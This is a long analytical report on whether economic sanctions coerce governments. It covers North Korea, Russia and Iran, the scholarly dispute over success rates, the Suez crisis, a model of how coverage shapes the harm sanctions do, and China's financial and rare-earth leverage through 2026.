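| Stolen cryptocurrency | January to October 2026 | $7.4 billion |
| Support for Russia's war | Since 2022, in total | $22 billion |

In 2025, before subtracting the cost of laundering, theft and foreign labour together brought in about as much as the banned exports once had. They don't replace the jobs that coal mines and clothing factories provided, but the money goes straight to the government, which suits a state that wants to buy weapons.

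### Whether sanctions slowed the weapons programme

North Korea tested its sixth nuclear device in September 2017 and has not tested another. It also fired no missiles for well over a year after November 2017. Kim et al. note that the halt came right after the last round of sanctions, which may suggest that the sanctions worked.

Other explanations fit the dates equally well. President Trump had threatened war in 2017. Kim Jong Un announced in April 2018 that his weapons were developed and he needed no more tests, then held summits with Trump in Singapore and Hanoi. With the sanctions still in force, North Korea resumed short-range missile tests in May 2019, and in 2022 it fired more ballistic missiles than in any earlier year, including some that could reach the United States.

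The Hanoi summit, in February 2019, is better evidence that the sanctions mattered. North Korea offered to dismantle its main nuclear site at Yongbyon if the United States lifted the parts of the 2016 and 2017 resolutions that hurt the civilian economy. Trump wanted more than Yongbyon and refused. Kim Jong Un evidently thought relief was worth a real concession, and he asked for an end to the trade bans, which had hurt him most. In 2021 he admitted that his economic plan had failed and blamed "external factors". But because Trump refused the offer, the sanctions produced no concession at Hanoi, and nobody knows whether Kim would have kept his side of the bargain.

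The sanctions probably slowed the building of weapons, because they banned machinery the programme could use and took away foreign currency, but there is no good evidence of how much. The arsenal still grew. The Stockholm institute SIPRI estimated it at 10 to 20 warheads at the start of 2018 and about 50 at the start of 2025. The night-lights study cannot show how much the sanctions slowed the programme, because it measures factories in general, and a government can protect its weapons plants while other factories decline, as Russia has done with its arms industry.

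Harsher sanctions might not have changed the outcome. In January 2020 North Korea closed its borders to keep out the coronavirus, and its recorded trade with China fell by about 80 percent that year. The closure came close to the full embargo that Kim and colleagues simulate, which cuts manufacturing output by 44 percent in their model. The government kept the borders largely shut for more than three years without offering to give up any weapons.

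Another offer like the one at Hanoi is probably less likely now. Adam Farrar, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics quoted by Lee, thinks that stolen money, closer ties with Moscow and renewed attention from Beijing give Kim Jong Un less reason to compromise. In October 2026 North Korea's foreign ministry said that sanctions would not affect its status as a nuclear weapons state, according to Yonhap's *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). Any government under sanctions would say that, but it is easier to believe now than in 2019, when Kim was still asking for relief.

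## How these cases compare with the wider record of sanctions

Of the main campaigns against Russia, Iran and North Korea, only the pressure on Iran before 2015 won a large concession that the target then carried out. The campaigns differed in what the senders demanded, how much they covered and what ways around the sanctions the targets found.

| Campaign | Main demand | Coverage | Main outlet | Cost to the target | Concession |
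|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2022–26 | End the war in Ukraine | Most dollar and euro banking, but few limits on oil sales outside the West until 2025 | India and China | Consumption about 9% lower | None |
| Iran, 2012–15 | No enrichment, later limits on it | Buyers of 89% of its oil cut their purchases | Smaller sales to China and others | Usable oil income down by about three quarters | Strict nuclear limits |
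| Iran, 2018 to early 2026 | No enrichment; curbs on missiles and allies | Most oil buyers in 2019, far fewer later | Small Chinese refineries | Oil exports down over 80% by late 2019, then a large recovery | None |
| Iran, since July 2026 | Nuclear concessions and an open strait | Nearly all oil shipped by sea, through a naval blockade | Iraq and overland trade | Almost no oil exports by tanker | None of substance |
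| North Korea, 2016–19 | Give up nuclear weapons | UN bans on 88% of exports | China | Manufacturing output about 13% lower | None, though it offered to dismantle one site |

The costs are different kinds of estimate, so they can't be ranked. The Russian figure, for instance, is the sum of Itskhoki and Mukhin's separate estimates for the period to September 2024. We also can't judge how often sanctions work from five campaigns against three unusual governments. That requires a larger record, and scholars disagree about how to interpret it.

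### How often sanctions succeed

The best-known count comes from Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. In the 1990 edition they judged 115 cases since 1914 and found 40 successes, about a third. They gave each case two marks from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender got what it wanted and one for how much sanctions contributed, and multiplied them:

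success score = policy result × sanctions contribution

A score of 9 or more counts as a success. If a sender got everything it wanted (4) but sanctions made only a minor contribution (2), the case scores 8 and fails. If the result was somewhat successful (3) and sanctions made a modest contribution (3), it scores 9 and passes.

The success rate depended on the goal. By their count, sanctions succeeded in 52 percent of attempts to destabilise a government, 33 percent of attempts to win modest policy changes and 25 percent of attempts to win major ones, such as giving up territory. They class nuclear non-proliferation as a modest change, though the Iranian and North Korean governments would surely disagree.

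Pape re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only five. He attributed 18 to force, found no significant concession in eight, treated six as trade disputes and called three indeterminate. One of his examples is Suriname, where the United States and the Netherlands suspended aid in 1982 to make the military ruler drop his ties with Cuba and the Soviet Union. Hufbauer and his co-authors cite it as a case where sanctions made a modest contribution. But the ruler ordered the Cuban ambassador out on the day American troops invaded Grenada, another Caribbean state with Cuban ties.

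The five successes that Pape accepts are mostly small. The Soviet Union released six British prisoners in 1933, Canada agreed not to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, and El Salvador agreed not to free three murderers. South Korea cancelled a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, and Nepal agreed not to buy weapons from China. After removing 30 entries that he thinks don't belong in the data, Pape puts the success rate at 5 out of 85, or 6 percent.

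Pape's figure is probably too low. He looked for mistakes only among the claimed successes, so his recount could lower the rate but not raise it. His rule for mixed cases also favours force. If we credited sanctions in half of the 18 cases he assigns to force, the rate would be roughly 16 percent. But his argument about what to count is the stronger one, and several of his corrections are hard to dispute. In 1925, for example, the League of Nations considered sanctions on Greece, rejected them and chose a naval demonstration instead. Elliott and Pape later resumed the dispute, and Pape maintained his position in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

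Economists have since built a much larger collection. *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025) describes a release with 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. Using an earlier release, The New York Times (2022) reported that senders fully achieved about 35 percent of their stated goals and at least partly achieved about half. Two of the researchers cautioned that judgments of success are partly subjective.

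These figures resemble Hufbauer's, but they come from an easier test. The researchers counted sanctions as successful if the sender's goal was achieved, whether or not the sanctions caused it. If a war ends because one side runs out of soldiers, sanctions meant to end it can count as a success.

The success rate also depends on how unfinished cases are counted. Yalcin and colleagues find that governments rarely lift sanctions. If 30 of 100 campaigns have succeeded, 30 have failed and 40 are still running, the success rate is 50 percent among finished campaigns but 30 percent among all campaigns.

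Researchers also disagree about the trend. Hufbauer and his co-authors found that the success rate was lower after 1973, at 24 percent, while Felbermayr, Kirilakha and colleagues found in *The global sanctions data base* that it rose until 1995 and then fell. Since careful researchers disagree about the direction of change, the success rate itself is probably uncertain too.

### Whether the three targets are typical

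Most sanctions are much milder than those on Russia, Iran and North Korea. The most common goal by far is to defend human rights, according to Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*. About 80 percent of sanctions regimes don't restrict trade directly, and complete trade bans have affected fewer than one in a thousand pairs of countries since 2003. The average success rate therefore includes many cases like freezing a few generals' bank accounts, from which we can learn little about cutting off a central bank.

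A better comparison is with other targets whose economies suffered badly. Pape lists eight cases in which sanctions cost at least 4.6 percent of national output. He counts one success, Nepal, which had the smallest loss of the eight. In Lesotho, South Africa was imposing sanctions and raiding the country at the same time, so either could explain the result. Sanctions failed in the other six cases, including Iran, which lost an estimated 14.3 percent of its output when Western countries boycotted its oil from 1951. The prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, did not give in, and a coup directed by the CIA removed him.

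Across his whole data set, Pape finds no statistically significant relationship between how much a target loses and whether sanctions succeed. The failures in Russia and North Korea are therefore normal for severe sanctions, and the Iranian agreement of 2015 is unusual. The finding doesn't prove that harm is useless, because senders impose the harshest sanctions when they demand the most.

Experts have become more doubtful that sanctions can make an invader withdraw. Felbermayr and colleagues recall that in 1990 economists tended to think sanctions would drive Saddam Hussein's army out of Kuwait within a year. The United States and its allies went to war instead. Sanctions continued after the war and, by Pape's figures, cut Iraq's output by 48 percent for more than five years without making Saddam yield. In 2022 almost all scholars predicted that sanctions would hurt Russia's economy but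 would not make Russia leave Ukraine.

Early and Cilizoglu (2020) point out in *Economic Sanctions in Flux* that most research on sanctions rests on older data. Much of that data predates the laws that threaten foreign banks with the loss of their dollar accounts, which also limits the record's value as a guide to financial sanctions.

### Threats that never became sanctions

Lists of imposed sanctions leave out cases in which a government gave way to the threat alone. The Global Sanctions Data Base, for example, does not record threats.

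Under the bargaining condition, a target that believes the threat should concede at once if p × L is greater than V. Senders therefore mostly impose sanctions on targets for which p × L is less than V, and those targets have already decided that the harm is worth bearing. Lacy and Niou use a formal model to reach the same conclusion, that sanctions likely to work will do so at the threat stage.

Suppose a powerful state threatens 100 targets with sanctions. Fifty concede immediately. The state imposes sanctions on the other 50, and five of those concede later. Counting only the imposed sanctions gives a success rate of 10 percent, although the state got its way in 55 of the 100 disputes.

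*The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) found strong statistical support for this argument and concluded that scholars had undervalued economic coercion. A second database, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), covers threats as well as sanctions up to 2005. The New York Times reported that the overall success rate in TIES is higher when threats are included.

The argument is convincing, but it supports the case for sanctions less than it may seem to. Drezner's data came from disputes over economic and regulatory goals. Changing a customs rule to keep access to the American market is a far smaller concession than abandoning a war or a weapons programme. Some threats also appear to work because the target never intended to do what the sender feared. Pape suspects this was true of El Salvador and its three prisoners.

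It also does not make the Russian, Iranian and North Korean cases look any better. Russia invaded Ukraine despite the prospect of sanctions, and Iran and North Korea had refused the main demands for years before the harshest sanctions began. For a target that has already refused, the record of imposed sanctions is the right evidence. A leader with great financial power might win many small disputes without anyone noticing and still fail in the few that matter most to its rivals.

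Threats have worked best against banks, as the American campaign against Iran showed. The economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger argue that a bank weighs the sender's threat against what it would lose by complying, perhaps a few customers, and ignores the harm to the country where those customers live. A government has to consider that wider harm, so a sender loses some of its advantage when it coerces governments instead of firms. This fits the Iran case well, since the Treasury could get more from banks than from Tehran.

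Lacy and Niou's model also explains why a sender may impose sanctions it expects to fail. If the sender never carried out its threats, later targets would stop believing them. The sanctions on Russia may help deter other invasions in this way, but nobody can measure how many they have prevented, if any.

### Suez, 1956

The best counterexample to this pessimism is the pressure that the United States put on Britain during the Suez crisis. Egypt nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal in July 1956. British and French troops landed in Egypt on 5 November in support of an Israeli attack, and the United States wanted them to leave. Britain accepted a ceasefire the next day and agreed in early December to withdraw completely.

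Britain was exposed because it had fixed the pound at $2.80. To keep it there, the Bank of England had to buy pounds with dollars whenever too many people wanted to sell. According to Treasury records cited by Pape, Britain lost $85 million of reserves in the week to 6 November. Two weeks later Harold Macmillan, the finance minister, told the cabinet that the losses for the month might reach $300 million. Britain had about $2 billion, enough for less than seven months at that rate. The reserves could have run out sooner, because people who expect a devaluation try to sell before it happens.

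If the pound had floated, Britain could have let it fall and kept its dollars, much as Russia let the ruble fall in 2022. Britain could also have devalued, as it had in 1949, but doing so again would have hurt the many Commonwealth countries that held their reserves in pounds, as well as London's standing as a financial centre.

The loss of oil supplies made Britain's shortage of dollars worse. Egypt blocked the canal with sunken ships, and saboteurs damaged a pipeline that carried Iraqi oil across Syria. Britain could replace some of the lost oil with oil from the Americas, but it had to pay in dollars. On 6 November the United States refused to let Britain use dollar credits to buy it.

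Later that month Washington also blocked Britain's access to the IMF, which lends foreign currency to members that are short of it. The US government's own holdings of sterling fell by only $11 million between the end of September and the end of the year, so the selling of pounds came from the market. Washington only had to withhold the help that could have stopped it. Once Britain had agreed to leave, the United States supported a large IMF loan.

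Pape credits the Soviet Union instead. On 5 November Moscow sent Britain and France letters that hinted at rocket attacks. On 7 November the prime minister, Anthony Eden, wrote to President Eisenhower about the danger of a major war and did not mention money. Pape also shows that Macmillan's later account exaggerated the first week's losses. This is good evidence that finance did not decide the ceasefire alone.

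It is much weaker evidence about the withdrawal. Pape dismisses the IMF measure because it came after the main crisis was over, but British troops were still in Egypt and Washington was using the money to get them out faster. Under his own rule about timing, the December decision should be credited to the financial pressure just applied rather than to a Soviet threat made four weeks earlier. Suez is therefore mixed evidence that financial coercion brought about the ceasefire, and fairly good evidence that it worked afterwards.

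Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott estimate that American pressure during the Suez crisis cost Britain and France 0.3 percent of their output. In the same crisis, Britain, France and the United States had imposed sanctions on Egypt to put the canal under international control. Egypt refused, although the sanctions cost it 3.4 percent of its output.

The bargaining condition can account for this. Britain's measured loss was small, but L also included an imminent devaluation. V was limited because Britain could leave Egypt without endangering the state, though the episode ended Eden's career. p was high because Britain had every reason to expect its closest ally to help once it complied.

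Britain's alliance with the United States probably mattered a great deal. Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, argues that both sides consider future disputes as well as the present one. A state is more willing to sanction a country with which it expects further disputes, but that country has more reason to refuse, because a concession now could weaken it next time. Britain did not expect repeated disputes with the United States, whereas Russia, Iran and North Korea do. Also unlike Britain, none of the three was defending a fixed exchange rate with borrowed dollars.

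### Why partial coverage is weak

Even if enough harm would make the target's government give in, the sender must be able to cause that much harm, which depends heavily on coverage. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) defines power as the loss a country would suffer if a dominant state cut off everything it controls. A simplified formula for this loss uses three quantities: s, the share of the country's spending that goes on an imported input; w, the share of that input's supply the sender controls; and σ, which measures how easily buyers can switch between foreign suppliers and must be greater than 1.

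When suppliers with share w stop selling, buyers have to make do with the rest. In the standard model of imperfect substitutes, the cost of getting the same use from the input is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − w))^(1/(σ − 1))

With σ = 3 and w = 80 percent, this is the square root of 5, so the cost rises to 2.2 times its old level. Taking the natural logarithm and multiplying by the input's share of spending gives the loss:

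loss ≈ s / (σ − 1) × ln(1 / (1 − w))

For an input that takes 5 percent of spending, the results are:

| Share of supply the sender controls | Loss if σ = 3 | Loss if σ = 1.78 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| 80% | 4.0% | 10.3% |
| 90% | 5.8% | 14.8% |
| 99% | 11.5% | 29.5% |

The second column of losses uses the value that Clayton and colleagues choose for financial services, which are hard to replace. In both columns, raising control from 90 to 99 percent adds as much to the losses as raising it from zero to 90 percent.

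*Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) reports that the United States and its allies supply upwards of 80 to 90 percent of financial services in many countries. It argues that the loss the United States could threaten would fall by half if an alternative grew from 1 to 10 percent of the market, although American officials take comfort from how small the Chinese alternatives are. The paper adds that a 10 percent alternative lets a medium-sized economy withstand much of the coercion. By the simplified formula, it could withstand about half, which is important but still leaves the sender with a lot of power. A fall in control from 95 to 85 percent would reduce the threatened loss by a little over a third.

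The short formula assumes that the country keeps dividing its spending between foreign and domestic versions of the input in the same proportions, while the full formula lets it shift towards whichever is the better deal. The short formula also leaves out a multiplier. Clayton and colleagues measure lost profits, which, with their chosen returns to scale, are four times the figures above. Because profits are about a fifth of income in their model, a 4.0 percent entry in the table means a loss of 16 percent of profits but only about 3.2 percent of national income.

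Both versions describe the medium run, after firms have found the best substitutes they can, so the first weeks could be much worse. Both also assume that the remaining suppliers can expand and won't raise their prices.

North Korea shows how much sanctions can depend on one country. China accounts for more than 90 percent of its recorded trade. If China joins the sanctions, w is at least 90 percent and the logarithm is 2.3. Without China, w is at most 10 percent and the logarithm is about 0.1, so the threat is about 20 times weaker. China supported the UN bans, but North Korea still didn't give up its weapons, because a larger L doesn't guarantee a concession when V is very high.

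The Russian case fits the formula less well. Clayton and colleagues think Russia blunted the 2022 sanctions by building payment systems and links to China after 2014. That explains some of the result, but Russia was still heavily exposed when the war began. The senders also chose to leave most energy payments open, so they used much less coverage than they had.

Russia's dependence fell further during the war, and by 2025 Western currencies accounted for 15 percent or less of its trade payments. If the senders' coverage were limited to those payments, cutting them off would cost Russia 0.4 percent in the σ = 3 column, compared with 4.0 percent at 80 percent coverage. Actual coverage is higher, because American threats also made Chinese banks refuse payments in yuan. But each round of sanctions gives the target and its partners another reason to move business beyond the senders' reach.

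The weakest assumption is easiest to see in oil sales. Russian crude has recently sold for about 22 percent less than comparable grades, partly because the remaining buyers could bargain for lower prices. An equivalent formula for customers predicts a much smaller loss, because one barrel is an excellent substitute for another. With σ at 21, a seller that lost the buyers of half its oil would lose only 3.5 percent of its oil income. Sanctions that cover only some buyers can therefore hurt more than the formula predicts, though much of the money the seller loses goes to third countries.

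Broad coalitions also have a poor record. Drezner notes in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* that repeated statistical tests find either no link or a negative one between cooperation among senders and success. Selection may explain some of this, since governments build coalitions mainly against difficult targets. Even a broad coalition can also leave gaps in practice. Yalcin and colleagues estimate that the sanctions of 2022 and 2023 reduced Russia's trade with the senders by about 24 percent relative to its trade with other countries, but the effect varied greatly. It was largest for the United States and Canada and smallest for Britain and Japan. Within the EU, where every member had the same legal duties, Sweden, Poland and the Czech Republic cut their trade far more than Malta, Estonia and Latvia.

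### States that profit from breaking sanctions

The political scientist Bryan Early divides the third countries that keep sanctioned states supplied into those that trade for profit and those that give support, usually aid, for political reasons. Profit-seekers can include the sender's own allies, whose firms see a market that competitors have left and whose governments doubt that an ally will punish them severely. Turkey, a NATO member, did a good deal of business with Russia after 2022. Russia's support for North Korea fits the political type better.

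The coverage formula suggests that profit-seekers will be hardest to stop when the senders are close to success. With σ = 3, the target's cost for the input rises by 41 percent when half the supply disappears, by 124 percent when 80 percent does, and tenfold when 99 percent does. The last few suppliers can therefore charge far more than the first ones asked to leave could. Russia has paid such premiums, for example on Chinese machinery with possible military uses.

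Some third countries have also made trade with the target easier. Yalcin and colleagues compared actual trade between countries with the amount expected given conditions in every market. They found that after 2021 Russia's trade with China, Turkey and especially India grew by more than the diversion of trade from the West could explain. They infer that the direct costs of trading with these countries fell, and suggest that Russia might even have gained on balance.

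A net gain seems unlikely. The study infers trade costs from the amount of trade, while price data show Russia paying more for many imports and accepting less for its oil. But the finding suggests that firms and banks in these countries invested in new routes, which won't disappear when a sender announces new sanctions.

Secondary sanctions are the sender's main tool against outsiders who help the target, but they deterred large Turkish and Chinese banks much better than small refineries in Shandong. A government that helps the target for strategic reasons is even harder to deter, because it may accept losses that no private firm would.

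## Whether financial sanctions could coerce China

China has helped Russia, Iran and North Korea survive sanctions, and it is also the industrial state that most arguments about an AI race are about. Nobody has tried full financial sanctions on it, so any judgment has to rest on estimates and smaller disputes. The most detailed estimates are in *Sanctioning China in a Taiwan crisis*, which the Atlantic Council, a think tank, published with the research firm Rhodium Group in June 2023. It covers what the G7 governments could do if China, without invading, put severe pressure on Taiwan, the self-governing island it claims.

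### What China has to lose

At the end of 2022 China had $3.3 trillion in reserves, 95 percent of them in foreign currency. At least $1.1 trillion was in US government bonds at American custodians, with more at custodians in Belgium, and about $300 billion was in corporate bonds and shares. Most of the rest was in euros, yen and pounds. The United States, Europe and Japan together could therefore freeze up to ten times as much as they froze of Russia's reserves. China may have moved some of this money since, but few markets beyond the reach of the sanctioning countries could absorb $3 trillion.

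China's trade also depends on foreign banks. Traders settle 77 percent of its $6.8 trillion in annual trade in currencies other than the yuan, mainly dollars and euros, so Chinese banks need foreign correspondent banks to make and collect those payments. In 2024, many Chinese banks refused Russian payments because they feared losing these correspondents. But Chinese banks need little foreign credit, because they borrow mainly from Chinese savers. G7 banks had only $112 billion in claims on them.

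China imports roughly 70 percent of its crude oil and more than 80 percent of its soybeans. Financial sanctions would make these imports harder to pay for but would not physically block the shipments. Small Chinese refineries already pay for Iranian oil in yuan through small banks, and Brazil and Angola, which depend on selling to China, would have good reason to arrange similar payments.

Export markets may be China's greatest weakness. *Retaliation and resistance* (Wright, Kratz and colleagues, 2024), the sequel to the 2023 study, reports that more than 100 million Chinese jobs depend on foreign demand, nearly 45 million of them on demand from the G7.

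### What protects it

China accounts for nearly 30 percent of the world's manufacturing, so its customers would struggle to replace it. Wright and colleagues estimate that the G7 depends on more than $477 billion of Chinese goods that Beijing could hold back.

China's existing capital controls would reduce the danger of a panic like Russia's in 2022. Its government also owns the largest banks and could order them to keep lending.

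China's own payment system is a weaker defence against sanctions than its fame suggests. The Cross-border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which China opened in 2015, settles yuan payments between banks and can also carry their messages. For dollar payments, SWIFT carries the messages and clearing systems such as CHIPS in New York settle the payments. The Atlantic Council cites research finding that CHIPS had ten times as many participants as CIPS and settled forty times as many transactions. CIPS has grown quickly since then, and China's central bank reported that it handled about 175 trillion yuan ($24 trillion) in 2024, 43 percent more than in 2023. But chains of correspondent banks still connect far fewer banks in yuan than in dollars.

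China's capital controls also limit the yuan's use abroad. A Brazilian exporter who accepts yuan can buy Chinese goods with it but can't easily invest it or exchange large amounts of it. If China relaxed its controls, more foreigners would accept yuan, but Chinese savers could also move their money out in a crisis. Beijing will therefore find it hard to have both a currency that replaces the dollar and strong protection against capital flight.

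China's stockpiles would delay the effects of sanctions. Outside estimates in 2025 put its crude oil stocks at over a billion barrels, about three months of imports, and it holds roughly half of the world's wheat stocks.

### The Taiwan scenarios

The mildest financial scenario in the Atlantic Council study is sanctions on a small bank with military customers. The United States has cut off Chinese banks before, including the Bank of Kunlun in 2012 over Iran and the Bank of Dandong in 2017 over North Korea. Dandong had handled only $844 million in cross-border payments in 2016, so cutting it off had little effect on the world economy. Both banks could still deal with other Chinese banks, which weakened the sanctions, and the study predicts the same problem in a Taiwan crisis.

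In the harshest scenario, the G7 would sanction China's central bank, its finance ministry and its four largest banks, which hold a third of the country's banking assets. It would freeze most of China's reserves and around $586 billion of the four banks' foreign assets. The study estimates that at least $3 trillion a year in trade and investment would be at risk.

The banks don't publish how many cross-border payments they handle, so the study assumes that their share of those payments equals their share of the banking sector's foreign assets. Its figures let us roughly reproduce the result:

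share of the four banks = $586 billion / $1.5 trillion = 39%

cross-border flows = $6.8 trillion of trade + $1.1 trillion of investment and income = $7.9 trillion

flows at risk = 39% × $7.9 trillion = $3.1 trillion

The $3 trillion is the value of payments that would need a new route, so China's loss would be smaller if other banks took over quickly. According to the study, the total is probably an undercount, but its accuracy depends on the 39 percent figure.

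In the study's forecast, the yuan falls and trade suffers badly at first, but China does not run out of foreign currency. China sells more abroad than it buys, so dollars would keep arriving once exporters had moved to unsanctioned banks. A cheaper yuan would also help them win customers from foreign competitors. This forecast depends on the G7 leaving enough banks unsanctioned. Governments willing to keep sanctioning the banks that China's trade moved to, as the EU has done with Russia's trade, could do far more damage.

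It would also damage itself. The study compares what several measures would put at risk on each side:

| Measure | At risk for China | At risk for the G7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on the central bank and four largest banks | Most of its reserves; $586 billion of bank assets | $126 billion that Chinese banks owe; much of the $3 trillion in trade and investment |
| Export bans covering five large industries | $153 billion of inputs; $225 billion of sales to the G7 | 1.3 million jobs; a quarter of its imports in those industries |
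| Sanctions on two aircraft makers | $2.2 billion of parts | $33 billion of aerospace exports, if China retaliates |

The dollar value of withheld goods can understate the damage, though. Only 14 of the 82 main suppliers of China's C919 airliner are Chinese, and half of those are joint ventures with foreign firms. The airliner also needs foreign engines, so withholding $2.2 billion of parts could halt a programme worth many times that.

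Wright and colleagues estimate that China's likely response to full sanctions would put at risk $358 billion of G7 exports and at least $460 billion of G7 investment in China. They doubt that Beijing would match every measure, because doing so would eliminate too many Chinese jobs. They expect it to restrict trade in goods where the disruption would hurt the G7 more than China, such as rare earths and drug ingredients.

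More recent estimates mostly concern war. Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 percent of world output, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Most of that would come from fighting and lost computer chips, so the estimate is a poor guide to the cost of sanctions alone. It does suggest that governments might use sanctions that look ruinous in peacetime once a war had already stopped most trade, because the sanctions would then add less to the total cost. But by then they would have failed to prevent the war.

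The United States also cannot count on other countries to join its sanctions. *Whither the Coalition?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, examined Singapore, India and Germany and found that each might refuse. People interviewed in all three countries doubted the Trump administration's commitment to Taiwan. *Economic Deterrence in a China Contingency* (Shatz, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) found that Australia, Japan and Britain were highly unlikely to impose sanctions before an attack without strong American pressure. CNAS still expects many foreign companies to obey American sanctions that their own governments have not adopted, because the companies need dollars, but only if Washington enforces the sanctions aggressively.

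### The rare-earths dispute of 2025

China has already used a physical product, rare earths, to put economic pressure on the United States. Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets in car motors, sensors and weapons. China refines 91 percent of the world's rare earths and makes 94 percent of the most widely used type of strong magnet, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University.

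On 4 April 2025, in response to President Trump's tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and some magnets that contain them. It issued the licences slowly. By June it had approved only about a quarter of the applications, according to CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*. China's magnet exports in May were 74 percent lower than a year earlier, according to S&P Global.

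Factories ran short of rare earths within weeks. Ford stopped making its Explorer in Chicago for a week in May, and Suzuki suspended production of the Swift. Fortune (2025) reported that European parts makers closed several production lines and plants. In June, Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, called the supply "hand-to-mouth", according to Argus Media's *Ford stops factories on tight rare earths supply* (2025).

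Washington and Beijing agreed a tariff truce in May, but licences still came slowly. Washington first tried to raise the pressure by restricting sales of chip-design software and aviation equipment to China and saying it would revoke Chinese students' visas. Less than two weeks later, Trump had authorised his negotiators to offer to ease the export restrictions in return for rare earths, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by RANE (2025). On 11 June the two governments settled on a framework under which China would supply rare earths and magnets and the United States would admit the students. American tariffs stayed at a combined 55 percent.

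The second round was faster. In late September the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. On 9 October China announced controls on five more rare earths and claimed the right to approve sales of foreign products containing even traces of Chinese ones. Trump threatened a further 100 percent tariff. Three weeks later he and Xi Jinping made a deal in South Korea, whose terms appear in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) and in Fortune (2025):

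| The United States | China |
|---|---|
| Suspended the ownership rule for a year | Suspended the October controls for a year |
| Dropped the threatened 100% tariff | Promised general licences for rare earths and other minerals |
| Cut an existing tariff by 10 percentage points | Suspended its retaliatory tariffs and promised to buy soybeans |
| Suspended its measures against Chinese shipping for a year | Promised to restrict chemicals used to make fentanyl |

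In much of this, each side was withdrawing measures it had just introduced. The ownership rule is the clearest American concession, because export controls are a security measure that American officials had usually refused to trade away.

### What has happened since

China's total magnet exports had recovered by December 2025, but United States magnet imports from China were 22 percent lower in the year to April 2026 than in the year before. CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* reports that China sent the United States 17 tons of yttrium, which protects jet engines from heat, between April and December 2025, compared with 333 tons in the eight months before the controls. American magnet makers still had trouble buying the raw materials they needed to compete with Chinese manufacturers, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Rare Earth Buyers Still See China Curbs Despite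 Trump Deal* (2025).

By September 2026 China was meeting only two thirds of its commitments on rare earths, according to a Financial Times report cited in the German Marshall Fund's *A Trump-Xi Summit Scorecard*. The April 2025 licensing rules remain in force. In November 2026 China extended its pause on the October controls by just two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It suspended a separate set of mineral controls until 27 January, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026). Short extensions let China maintain the threat of controls while the two governments negotiate over trade.

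The United States still withholds some of what China wants. It imposed new restrictions on AI chips in autumn 2026, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November without settling that dispute.

China's pressure has also pushed its customers to look for alternatives, as financial sanctions do. According to CSIS, the Trump administration has committed more than $7.3 billion to new rare-earth supplies, including a stake in the mining company MP Materials and a guaranteed minimum price for some of its output. In 2025 American mines and plants still supplied only a third of the rare earths the country used. New mines and refineries take years to build, so China will keep most of this leverage for some time.

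### Whether minerals worked faster than money

Judging by the dates alone, China got results faster than the countries sanctioning Russia. It got its first deal in about ten weeks and its second in about three, while sanctions have failed to coerce Russia in more than four and a half years.

A missing part can do damage very quickly. Suppose a $40,000 car contains $40 worth of restricted magnets. The carmaker would pay $400 for them, but if no factory outside China can supply them, it loses the whole sale. A blocked payment usually has a slower or more expensive alternative, because money from any bank will do. The coverage formula assumes that buyers can always substitute something, so it would badly underestimate the harm from a missing part.

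But the two campaigns made very different demands. China wanted relief from tariffs and export rules, some of them only weeks old, while Russia's opponents want it to abandon a war. V in the bargaining condition was therefore far smaller for Washington than for Moscow. Trump also had other reasons to make a deal, because the tariffs were hurting American importers and China had stopped buying American soybeans. Under Pape's test, the rare-earth controls would therefore get only part of the credit for the tariff cut, though the suspension of the ownership rule is hard to explain without them.

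The United States used tariffs, export controls and visas in the dispute but never threatened to cut off the dollar accounts of China's largest banks, so the dispute was not a contest between minerals and finance either. Russia did lose access to physical inputs, including Western chips and machine tools, and kept fighting.

Japan is a better test because China has used the same minerals there for a larger aim. CSIS says China restricted exports in 2026 to deter Japan from supporting Taiwan militarily. Exports of two important rare earths to Japan fell to zero in the first half of the year, and Japanese manufacturers could get only about two thirds of the rare earths they needed, according to Shine in the mining publication Skillings. The shortage is expected to last until at least 2027, which suggests that Japan is not about to give way. Control over physical supplies therefore probably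 does damage faster than control over finance, but a government can still refuse a demand that affects its security.

### The case that China is more vulnerable than Russia

China trades far more than Russia and would lose far more from sanctions. Shatz and colleagues note that China has been making its economy less susceptible to outside pressure, but that its growth and employment still depend heavily on exports. Russia's opponents were afraid to do without its oil and gas, whereas many of China's exports are goods that buyers can put off replacing, such as washing machines.

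China may also have underestimated the risk. *Hard, fast, and where it hurts*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, argues that European threats could be "game-changing" because Beijing has probably not planned for them. If so, a credible threat might change Beijing's plans before anyone had to impose sanctions.

These are good reasons to expect a large L, but V would be very large too. Xi has called unification with Taiwan inevitable, and backing down under foreign pressure could threaten his hold on power. Sanctions might also work too slowly. The Atlantic Council study cites war games suggesting that Taiwan, without foreign troops, could not hold out long enough for sanctions alone to weaken China's army.

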